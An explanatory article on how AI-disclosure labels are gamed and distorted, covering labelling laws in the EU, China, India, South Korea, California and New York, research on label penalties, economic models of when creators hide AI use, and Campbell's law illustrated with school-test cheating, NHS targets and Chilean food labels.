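# How labels disclosing AI involvement get gamed and distorted

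## What is an AI disclosure label, and what would make it accurate?

An AI disclosure label is any statement, tag, checkbox or embedded mark that indicates whether AI had a part in making content or reaching a decision. Examples include Meta's "AI info" caption on a picture, the box an advertiser ticks when uploading a video, and the invisible signal that an image generator writes into its output. Chinese regulators wrote their first rules on synthetic audio and video in 2019, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. In September 2023, Google announced that election advertisers would have to disclose synthetic content depicting real people or events. Labelling then spread to product photographs, ordinary posts and video, as Rijo recounts in *AI disclosure label* (2026).

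Most viewers cannot tell the output of current image, video and voice models from a photograph or a recording, so lawmakers and platforms have made whoever creates or publishes it responsible for disclosing that it came from AI. But these people often stand to lose by disclosing, because an advert may sell less, a writer may lose readers' trust, or a firm may take on legal duties.

### Who applies the label

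Authors can declare AI use themselves. YouTube asks creators to state whether a video contains "altered or synthetic" material. Google added a similar setting to its advertising systems in July 2026. In two of those systems, the advertiser's software must send either IS_SYNTHETIC or NOT_SYNTHETIC and cannot reset the field to blank. The author usually knows better than anyone whether AI was used, but also loses out if the label puts people off.

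A platform can add its own tag, whatever the author declared. To do this, it reads marks already in the file or runs an AI detector, software that estimates from the content alone whether AI produced it. YouTube now labels AI videos automatically, as Constantin notes in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). A platform has little at stake in any single post, but it did not see how the author made it, and its tags can be wrong. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" tag and applied it to genuine photographs retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. Photographers complained, and on 1 July Meta renamed the tag "AI info".

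The generating tool can also embed a mark when it produces a file. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal hidden in the content itself. Provenance metadata is information attached to the file that records how it was made and edited. Content Credentials, also known as C2PA, is the main industry standard for signing these records cryptographically. Text has lagged behind, but Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planned to give users a way to check text for a watermark that readers cannot perceive. A mark from the tool is first-hand evidence, but it has to stay with the file to be useful. In tests for *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025), just saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped out the metadata.

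China's rules use all three. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a platform that finds an embedded mark must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user declares AI use, it must say that the content *might* be AI-generated. If there is no mark or declaration but the platform's own checks find traces of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Ranking a declaration below an embedded mark is a little odd, since people who volunteer an unwelcome fact about their own post are usually telling the truth. Still, the wording gives viewers a hint of how the platform reached its conclusion, which most labels don't.

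### What the label describes

Most labels describe content, but some describe a decision or the use of AI in dealing with a person. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires firms that use "high-impact" AI to tell users in advance, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. A bank's assurance that a loan officer, not a model, rejected an applicant is also a label of this kind, though it denies AI involvement. A label can also describe the cause of an event, as when a company attributes layoffs to AI.

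These differ in how easily anyone can check them. A picture is a file that can carry a watermark or be run through a detector. A refused loan or a layoff leaves no such file, so outsiders need the organisation's internal records to test what it declares. Organisations can also have an incentive to overstate AI's role. A company may blame AI for job cuts because that is more flattering than admitting that sales were poor. This would be AI washing, which means claiming that AI did something it did not do, or did only in small part.

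### The duties in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, whose consolidated text is on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, gives providers and deployers different labelling duties. A "provider", the firm that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, must put machine-readable marks in the system's output. A "deployer", anyone who uses the system professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. Neither duty replaces the other. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that deployers cannot simply rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to perceive the label without special tools. A private individual who makes a deepfake at home and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act unless they regularly earn money that way.

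South Korea places the labeling duty on AI businesses, not their users, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Hidden metadata is enough for content that nobody would mistake for real, as Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports. India places the duty on "intermediaries", the online services through which people make or share synthetic material. It notified its amended rules on 10 February 2026, according to the Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026). Open's *Centre Notifies Strict Guidelines to Counter AI Misinformation and Deepfakes* describes the duty, and a minister restated it to parliament in August, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI-generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). An earlier draft would have required the label to cover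 at least 10% of a visual's area. The final rule requires only that the label be prominent, writes Singh (2026) in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*.

California requires toolmakers to include a hidden mark, but they need only offer users the option of a visible label, under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*. The law covers publicly accessible systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). Each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation, according to the National Law Review. New York's law, which is now in effect (Honigman, *Understanding New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*), is much narrower. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8420A* (2025) covers only adverts that use a "synthetic performer", a computer-made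 figure meant to pass for a human performer. It applies only if the advertiser actually knows the figure is there, and it lets the advertiser choose the form of the disclosure, according to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026).

| Where and since when | Who must label what | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2 August 2026 (existing systems had until 2 December to add hidden marks) | Toolmakers mark synthetic audio, images, video and text. Professional users visibly label deepfakes, and public-interest text published without human review or editorial control | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | European Commission |
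| China, 1 September 2025 | AI services add visible and hidden labels, platforms check files and tag posts, users declare | Left to other laws | AGORA |
| India, February 2026 | Services for making or sharing synthetic media label it visibly and add permanent metadata where they can | Possible loss of "safe harbour", a platform's legal protection | Open; Singh |
| South Korea, 22 January 2026 | AI businesses give advance notice of generative or high-impact AI and label realistic output | Up to 30 million won (about $20,300), only if a firm ignores a corrective order | International Trade Administration; Asia News Network |
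| California, 2 August 2026 | Makers of large generative systems embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and offer users a visible one | $5,000 per violation | Public.Law; National Law Review |
| New York, 9 June 2026 | Makers of adverts disclose synthetic performers | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for each later one | New York State Senate; Honigman |

Some of these penalties are lighter in practice than on paper. South Korea is generally deferring fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. European authorities began enforcing their rules only in August. By then, more than 180 organisations had signed the voluntary code of practice, which firms can use to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

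China has a longer record of enforcement. One campaign ended with penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Those totals also include cases of impersonation and invented news, and they don't show how much unlabelled material stayed up. China Daily reported that in April 2026 regulators also warned the video editor CapCut and two AI apps, Catbox and Dreamina, over labelling failures and penalised the staff responsible. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* argues that the authorities do not really expect full compliance and instead police whether non-compliance "stays within a tolerable range". Mantzarlis took a similar view of the large platforms, which in October 2025 appeared to accept that their labels would miss much of the AI content made with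 other companies' tools.

### Coverage and false labels

How many missing labels are tolerable depends on what people want to infer from a label or from its absence. Two numbers are enough to work this out. The first is coverage, which is how often items that should carry a label do carry one. The second is the false label rate, which is how often items that should not carry a label carry one anyway.

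In a hypothetical set of 1,000 items, AI made 300 and people made 700. Labels appear on 30% of the AI-made items and, by mistake, on 1% of the human-made ones.

| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Human-made | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| All items | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

Readers can trust a label here, since 90 of the 97 labelled items (93%) are AI-made. They learn very little from a missing label, because 210 of the 903 unlabelled items (23%) are also AI-made, compared with 30% of all items.

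In general, if *p* is the share of items that AI made, *c* the coverage and *f* the share of human items with a false label, the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

In the example, raising coverage from 30% to 90% would cut the share of unlabelled items that are AI-made from 23% to about 4%. If coverage stayed at 30% but AI's share of all items grew from 30% to 60%, 51% of unlabelled items would be AI-made, even though nobody had become less honest. False labels do the most damage where AI content is rare. With the same 1% error rate, nearly two in five labels would be on human work if AI made only 5% of the items.

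Coverage is hard to measure because someone has to know whether the unlabelled items involved AI. A tester can upload files of known origin and count how many are labelled, but the result may not hold for ordinary uploads, some of which come from people trying to avoid the label. A researcher can instead run an AI detector over real posts, but the detector's mistakes then affect the estimate.

The definition also depends on what "should" means. If AI drafts a newspaper article and an editor reviews its substance and takes responsibility for it, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires no visible label. Omitting the label is then legally correct, but it still misleads any reader who takes its absence to mean that a person wrote the article.

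### Four ways a label goes wrong

Concealment means knowingly leaving off a label that the rules require, as when an advertiser picks NOT_SYNTHETIC for a video it generated with AI. This directly lowers coverage. China's Measures forbid maliciously deleting, altering or hiding labels. They also forbid supplying tools for doing so, which suggests that the drafters expected a trade in label removal.

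Reclassification is harder to spot. The author describes the same work under a more favourable category, typically "AI-assisted" instead of "AI-generated", and any law that exempts light editing makes this possible. Reclassification can also raise official coverage without adding any labels. Suppose authors redescribe 100 of the 210 unlabelled AI-made items in the example as AI-assisted, and assisted work needs no label. Now 200 items need a label and 90 have one, so official coverage rises from 30% to 45%, although the reader still faces the same 903 unlabelled items.

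Agencies may also over-label, applying the label regardless of the facts, because a needless label carries less risk than a missing one. New York's fine is for failing to disclose, so a cautious agency with hundreds of adverts to clear may find it cheapest to tag them all. China's Measures forbid malicious fabrication of labels, but tagging everything out of caution is hardly malicious. If labels went on all 300 AI-made items and half of the human-made ones, coverage would be perfect and any unlabelled item would be human-made, but 350 of the 650 labels, or 54%, would be false.

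Those three are gaming because somebody chooses the label for its consequences rather than its accuracy. Neglect and technical failure are different because nobody sets out to gain from them. A toolmaker may never build in the mark, a platform's upload process may discard the metadata, or an automatic tag may misfire, as Meta's did in 2024. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a platform knows that its tag misses most AI posts but decides that fixing it isn't worth the money. Viewers also can't tell whether an upload process discarded a label or an author removed it, so low coverage alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

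## When does it pay to hide AI use?

Hiding AI use benefits people when a label would harm them more than the risk of exposure. Researchers measure the harm from a label, called the label penalty, as the difference between people's reactions to the same material with and without the label.

### How large is the penalty?

In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, styled as a BBC News page (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). The participants came from a panel recruited at random by postal address, so they represent the public better than the paid volunteers in most such studies. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the others did, or about 4%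 of the scale's range. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it.

The effect is also small for pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI images that had already circulated online. In the first, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations and had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. A "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations.

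In 16 experiments with 27,491 people, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans) found that creative writing also got lower marks when readers believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

The largest effects come from Instagram posts. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 325 and 371 people, who looked at profiles with pictures labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. *AI labels reduce social media engagement* (Sørensen) gives the effect sizes. On emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, the "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points and the "AI-enhanced" label by about 24. On informative posts, the drops were about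 27 and 13 points. When people learned about the AI enhancement only after seeing an emotional post, the drop was about 13 points smaller. Delaying the disclosure made no difference for fully AI-generated posts.

These figures probably overstate what an ordinary creator loses by adding a label. The comparison posts carried an explicit "human-created" label, whereas a post that hides AI use usually carries no label. People in an experiment are also more likely to notice the label than people browsing a platform. Wessel complains that many platforms deliberately make their labels easy to overlook, and cites Meta figures in which only about 0.006% of users engaged with AI labels.

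Data from TikTok point to a smaller loss. *Made with AI* (2025) combines six experiments with engagement data from the platform after it introduced AI disclosures. Labelled posts got roughly 7–8% fewer likes, according to a summary in *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* by Sherlock Communications. This figure is only a rough guide because Sherlock is a PR agency.

Disclosing AI use also lowers trust in the person behind the work. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found this effect in every one of 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with the grading (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread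 the work or that a human had reviewed the output. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference, so a legal duty to label doesn't seem to remove the stigma. Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use.

### When does it appear?

Not every study finds a penalty. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI-label and no-label groups was only 0.11 points, and the three groups also showed no significant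 differences in how accurate they found the message or how willing they were to share it. Nearly 95% of the AI-label group believed the label, so few could have missed it.

This is good evidence against a large penalty, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.73 points to a gain of 1.96, so the label could still have removed up to 18% of the message's effect.

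The label did not change support for a policy in either the American or the British study. Readers can assess an argument for themselves when the reasoning is on the page. The results on accuracy differed, perhaps because the American label attributed the messages to an "expert" model and the messages relied heavily on evidence.

Unfamiliarity with AI may also explain part of the British result. Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article, which cut the accuracy penalty from roughly 0.24 points to 0.08. If unfamiliarity does contribute, the penalty on news may have shrunk since 2024 as more people have started using AI. Familiarity is unlikely to remove the penalty everywhere, though, since Schilke and Reimann found that it was smaller but still present among people with favourable attitudes to technology.

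Audiences seem to mind AI use most when they value the person as well as the product. In a follow-up, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* found that people who disclose AI use seem less typical of their profession, less committed to the job and less authentic. TikTok viewers took a label as a sign that the creator had made less effort, and so felt less attached to the creator. A poet or an influencer therefore has more to lose from disclosing AI use than a shop posting its opening hours, and some firms gain from an AI label.

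The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a detailed account of how a newsroom had used AI lowered readers' trust, but a one-line disclosure did not. The study had only 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line version.

Readers' beliefs about whether content is AI-made may matter more than the label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a closely matched AI image, each with or without a credit or label. They then offered a newsletter from the same outlet. Sign-up rates ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the groups, and neither the image nor the label had a significant effect. But people who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even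 when it was a real photograph. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI.

### The arithmetic of hiding

Suppose a piece of work earns *R* without a label. A label costs a share *f* of that, where *f* now stands for the label penalty. If the creator hides the AI use, someone discovers it with probability *b*, and the creator then loses a share *k* of the earnings and pays a fine *p*. For a creator who cares only about money, hiding pays when

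*b*(*kR* + *p*) < *fR*.

Suppose a work earns *R* = 100 without a label, labelling it loses a share *f* = 0.2 of that, and being caught hiding AI use loses a share *k* = 0.5. If the chance of being caught is *b* = 0.3 and there is no fine, labelling costs 20 and hiding costs 15 on average, so hiding is cheaper by 5. A fine of about 17 for those caught would remove that gain. If the chance of being caught falls to 5%, the fine has to rise to 350, three and a half times what the work earns.

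This is a simplified illustration with invented numbers, but it shows how much depends on detection. The fine that makes hiding and labelling equally costly is *R*(*f*/*b* − *k*), which rises steeply as *b* falls. With *R* = 100 and *k* = 0.5, it takes these values:

| Label penalty | 60% chance of discovery | 30% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None needed | None needed | 50 |
| 20% | None needed | 17 | 350 |
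| 45% | 25 | 100 | 850 |

New York's $1,000 fine for a first undisclosed synthetic performer would deter much less concealment when discovery is unlikely. With a 20% label penalty and a 30% chance of discovery, it would deter concealment in adverts worth up to $6,000 to the advertiser. With a 5% chance, that limit would fall to about $290.

Without a fine, labelling can be cheaper than hiding AI use only if exposure costs more than the label, however likely discovery is. In the example, the chance of discovery must also exceed *f*/*k*, or 40%. Schilke and Reimann's finding that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does is therefore encouraging, although they measured trust, not income.

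Looking at one item at a time understates the risk of hiding AI use for people with a reputation to protect. Someone who hides it in 20 items, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery, has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, and a single discovery may lead clients to doubt the other 19 items.

The loss from labelling also depends on how many viewers notice the label. If only one in ten does, a 20% penalty among those viewers becomes a 2% loss overall. A creator then loses 2% by labelling and still loses 15% by hiding AI use, so even a selfish creator would label. Platforms can reduce the loss from honest labelling by making labels inconspicuous, but then few viewers learn anything from them.

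### When does a platform want disclosure?

Platforms also have their own interests. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that takes a commission *r* on what creators earn. The platform first decides whether to rely on its detector alone or to require disclosure as well, with a penalty *p* for creators it catches hiding AI use. Each creator then makes one item, by hand or with AI, and decides whether to disclose any AI use. Finally, viewers respond to the content and the label.

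A human-made item is worth 1 to viewers and costs *c* to make. An AI-made item is worth *v* and costs *δc*, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. Viewers who know that AI made the item value it at only a share *g* of *v*. This share varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, because some audiences dislike AI much more than others. If the platform exposes a creator who hid AI use, the item keeps only a share *m* of this reduced value. Wu and colleagues call these shares *f* and *k*, but in the inequality above those letters stand for the value lost rather than the value kept. The detector classifies an item correctly with probability *b*.

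The creator's profit is then:

| Choice | Without a disclosure rule | With a disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Make it by hand | 1 − *r* − *c* | 1 − *r* − *c* |
| Use AI and say nothing | (1 − *r*)[*bgv* + (1 − *b*)*v*] − *δc* | (1 − *r*)[*b*(*gmv* − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*v*] − *δc* |
| Use AI and disclose it | Not required | (1 − *r*)*gv* − *δc* |

Comparing the last two entries in the right-hand column gives the earlier inequality, with *R* = *v*, *f* = 1 − *g* and *k* = 1 − *gm*. The model also includes the option of not using AI, audiences that differ, and a platform that sets the penalty in its own interest.

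To see what happens, suppose AI work is as good as human work and costs half as much. The other values are those that Wu and colleagues use in their figures: a 30% commission, a human production cost of 0.5, 60% detector accuracy and *m* = 0.8. Their formulas then give:

| | No rule | Rule without a penalty | Rule with the platform's best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators working by hand | 40% | 51% | 64% |
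| Creators using AI without disclosing it | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| Creators using AI and disclosing it | – | 23% | 36% |
| AI-made items that reach viewers unlabelled, as a share of all items | 24% | 11% | 0% |
| Average value to viewers | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.936 |
| Average creator profit | 0.274 | 0.251 | 0.245 |

The best penalty here is only 11% of what a human-made item earns. It ends concealment and raises the platform's revenue by about 5%, but lowers creators' profits by about 11%.

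The platform gains from the rule because it earns a share of revenue but pays none of the production costs. Without the rule, some creators switch to AI to save money even though their audiences dislike it, and the platform loses revenue. The rule pushes many of them back to working by hand.

Creators lose because none of their options pays better under the rule. Handmade work earns the same. Creators who hide AI use now lose more if the platform detects it. Those who disclose it always face the label penalty, whereas without the rule they would face it only when the detector worked.

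With the values above, a disclosure rule benefits the platform only when AI work is worth between about 0.64 and 1.36 times as much as human work. Below that range, nobody uses AI, so the rule makes no difference. Above it, AI work is so good that the platform would rather have more of it, with fewer labels to put viewers off.

If AI work is somewhat better than human work, the rule raises the platform's profit only when the cost of AI is also moderate. When AI work is 20% better, for example, producing it must cost between about 9% and 72% of what human production costs. If AI is almost free, most creators will use it anyway, and the rule mainly adds labels that make their work less valuable to viewers. If AI saves very little, the creators who adopt it are mostly those whose audiences hardly mind, so the platform has no reason to discourage them.

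This is worrying for laws that leave enforcement to platforms. If a law imposed the rule regardless, a platform in this example would start to tolerate some concealment once AI work was worth more than 1.3 times human work. Above about 1.9 times, it would set no penalty. Once it tolerated concealment, a more accurate detector would also reduce its profits, so it would have little reason to pay for one. The model leaves out reputation, regulators and advertisers, which might push platforms to enforce the rule more strictly.

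Some of its assumptions are hard to accept. For example, it assumes that human creators can always clear their names at no cost when the detector wrongly flags their work. With a detector that is right 60% of the time, 40% of human-made items would need an appeal. If each appeal cost a tenth of the item's earnings in lost time and attention, human creators would lose 4% of their earnings on average, which would make AI more attractive to some of them.

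It also assumes that viewers never discount unlabelled work. But when Adena and colleagues showed people the real photograph without a credit, 47% thought it was AI-made. If a credible disclosure rule reduced such suspicions, human creators could benefit, and the finding that creators lose overall might no longer hold. The benefit may be small, however, since adding the photographer's credit only reduced the figure to 43%.

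### Why doesn't silence give people away?

Viewers could in principle discourage people from hiding AI use by being suspicious of anything without a label. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the classic version of this argument, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose five writers used AI for none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of an article, and readers who knew this would pay 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 respectively. If nobody discloses, readers pay each writer the average, 80. The writer who used no AI can then earn 100 by proving it. That lowers the average for the other four to 75, so the writer worth 90 also gains by disclosing. The average falls to 70, then to 65, and each time the silent writer who used the least AI gains by disclosing. Eventually only the all-AI writer stays silent, and readers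 can infer that this writer used AI for everything. Economists call this process unravelling, and it works without any law or fine.

This argument assumes that writers can easily prove what they say. A fruit seller can prove a box's weight by putting it on the scales, but a writer has no comparable way to show that no AI was involved. Its first step fails because anyone can claim to have written an article by hand. AI labelling rules also work in the opposite direction, asking people with unwelcome news to disclose it while everyone else stays silent, so human authors and people hiding AI use look the same.

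Readers must also draw the right conclusion from a missing label, and there is little sign that they do. When Gallegos and colleagues told some participants nothing about who wrote a message, 39% of them thought a human had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. In the newsletter experiment, 46% thought the unlabelled AI image was AI-generated, and almost the same share thought so of the uncredited real photograph. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, an experiment with 877 people in Germany, even found that labelling some images made the unlabelled ones look slightly more authentic. When viewers react that way, people gain more by hiding their use of AI.

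Even if viewers correctly estimated how many unlabelled items were made by AI, they would remove only part of the gain from hiding it. In the earlier example with 30% coverage, AI made 23% of the unlabelled items. If viewers value AI work 20% less, they should discount every unlabelled item by about 5%, which reduces the creator's gain from hiding from 20 to about 15. That roughly equals the expected loss from hiding when the chance of discovery is 30%. When the chance is 5%, the expected loss is only 2.5, so hiding still leaves the creator well ahead.

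If AI's share of all items rose to 60%, AI would have made 51% of the unlabelled ones, and the right discount on them would be about 10%. Creators who hid their AI use would gain only about 10, but human creators would lose 10% on everything they published.

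## What does Campbell's law predict, and where does it fail?

Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it monitors. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued this in a 1970s paper on planned social change.

These are separate claims, and Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, illustrates both. Officers under pressure to raise the rate sometimes recorded a complaint only once they had solved the case, which made the figure wrong. The indicator also distorted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed.

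The economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about Britain's attempts to control inflation through money supply targets. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it for control, because people then change their behaviour (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). This can happen without anyone falsifying a figure or doing worse work, whereas Campbell's law predicts corruption and harm.

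Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Later researchers had better data on how people respond when an indicator starts to matter. Some people falsify the record, some move what is being measured into a better category without changing it, and some actually change it.

### Changing the record

In 1996, Chicago's public schools raised the stakes of their annual multiple-choice tests. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and it could eventually be closed. The school system also began to hold back low-scoring pupils in certain grades. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt searched eight years of answer sheets for signs that teachers or administrators had cheated.

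They combined two kinds of evidence. The first was a big jump in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year, since altering an answer sheet teaches pupils nothing. If *g*₁ is the class's rank for improvement this year, from 0 to 1, and *g*₂ is the same pupils' rank next year, the measure is

*g*₁² + (1 − *g*₂)².

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71, while one that ranks in the middle both years scores 0.5. The second kind of evidence was odd patterns in the answers, such as identical answers to consecutive questions, or pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

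Strange answers can have an innocent explanation, and so can a jump in scores followed by a slump. In most classes the two signs were almost unrelated. But among the classes with the strangest answers, a jump followed by a slump was far more common than expected from this weak relationship. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, and estimated that 4–5% of classrooms had cheating on at least one test each year.

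The true figure was probably higher. When they simulated a teacher correcting three answers for a quarter of the class, their method caught only 4% of cases. It caught flagrant cheating much more often. In 2002 the school system let them retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original exam, under conditions that made tampering impossible. The classes they suspected most lost 16.2 points in reading, more than an average Chicago class gained in a year. Classes with large gains but normal-looking answers improved by another 0.5 points.

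Cheating also followed the incentives, rising after 1996 in low-scoring classes but not in average or high-scoring ones. Under the strictest definition, about 1.1% of classes cheated on any given test. For a class well below average, each of the two new policies raised that rate by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher had to handle two sets of correct answers.

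These teachers changed the record but not what their pupils knew. An advertiser who selects NOT_SYNTHETIC for an AI-generated video likewise changes only the record. AI labels are harder to investigate, though, because a school can retest pupils, but nobody can repeat the writing of a finished article.

### Changing the category

From 2001, the English government gave NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services, up to three stars. A few key targets, mostly for waiting times, counted heavily towards the rating. Managers of failing trusts faced public shaming and sometimes dismissal. Bevan and Hood collected what inspectors, auditors and doctors had found about the system's effects.

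| Target | How some trusts met it | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | A third of ambulance trusts "corrected" response times to less than 8 minutes | The record |
| Admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours | Staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds | The category |
| See new eye patients quickly | One hospital cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years | The care itself |

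The closest parallel to reclassifying AI-generated work as "AI-assisted" is the renaming of hospital trolleys, which gave them a more useful name but left patients lying on them. Loose definitions made this kind of relabelling easier. The share of emergency calls that ambulance trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and differences between patients can't easily explain so wide a range.

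The eye hospital is an example of Campbell's second claim. Its figures for new patients may have been accurate, but it met the target by neglecting patients the target didn't cover.

Still, care did improve in some ways. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Patients reported a smaller improvement. In surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%. Some patients may have misremembered, but that probably doesn't explain all of the 19-point gap.

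The rest of the UK, which didn't use star ratings, offers another comparison. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Auditors had found nine English trusts improperly adjusting their waiting lists, but this affected nearly 6,000 patient records, too few to explain the whole difference. Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in a note on Bevan's research, concluded that English waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". The targets seem to have reduced waiting times, though by less than the official figures showed.

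### Changing the thing itself

In June 2016, Chile began requiring warning labels on packaged foods high in sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. For solid foods, the first limits were 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. Manufacturers therefore had a strong reason to get their products just below these limits.

Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, found that of the 55 breakfast cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had fallen below it by 2018, and eight of those were right at the limit. Of the 27 above the sugar limit, nine had fallen below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams.

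The manufacturers had changed their recipes, although this clustering looks like gaming. The average sugar content of cereals, weighted by pre-law sales, fell by 11.5%, and their calorie content fell by 2.8%. Shoppers also bought about 26% less of the labelled cereals relative to unlabelled ones. The drop was about 40% for cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in calories. Purchases of cereals that people already thought of as high in calories dipped only temporarily.

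Barahona and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate how much consumers gained from the label. The gain would have been worth 1.1% of spending on cereal if manufacturers had kept their prices and recipes the same, but it was 1.8% with the changes they made. Much of the gain therefore came from firms trying to avoid the label.

One weakness in this evidence is that the researchers took the nutritional content from the tables on the packets, so a manufacturer could have appeared to improve its recipe just by printing a lower number. Lying would be risky, though, because anyone can buy a box of cereal and have a laboratory test it.

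The labels also became slightly less informative, though they remained accurate. After the law, more of the unlabelled cereals were just below the threshold for a warning, so the lack of a warning was weaker evidence that a cereal was low in sugar. This is an example of Goodhart's law without the corruption that Campbell predicted.

How manufacturers respond depends on what it costs to change the product. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) studied the full range of food sold by Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. Manufacturers reformulated nearly all the yogurts that exceeded the sugar limit but only about 5% of the cookies. Cheap sweeteners can replace the sugar in yogurt, but cookies need sugar for bulk and may crumble without it. When Chile tightened its limits in 2018 and 2019, products clustered at the new limits too, but mainly where reformulation was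 cheap. Firms showed little sign of cutting one unhealthy nutrient by adding more of another. Overall, shoppers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar.

A creator can likewise avoid an AI label by not using AI, as many do in the previous section's platform model. But unlike eating less sugar, which is good for most people, using less AI is only sometimes an improvement. Readers may be glad that a novelist has gone back to writing her own chapters. But a researcher who gives up a translation tool to keep the "no AI" box ticked may produce a paper that is harder to read.

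### Where the law fails

Some indicators stay reliable because little depends on them. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago distrusted the city's voting figures, despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted its census figures, which had few. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had made little use of the census. The census did undercount young Black men, but few people had a reason to falsify it.

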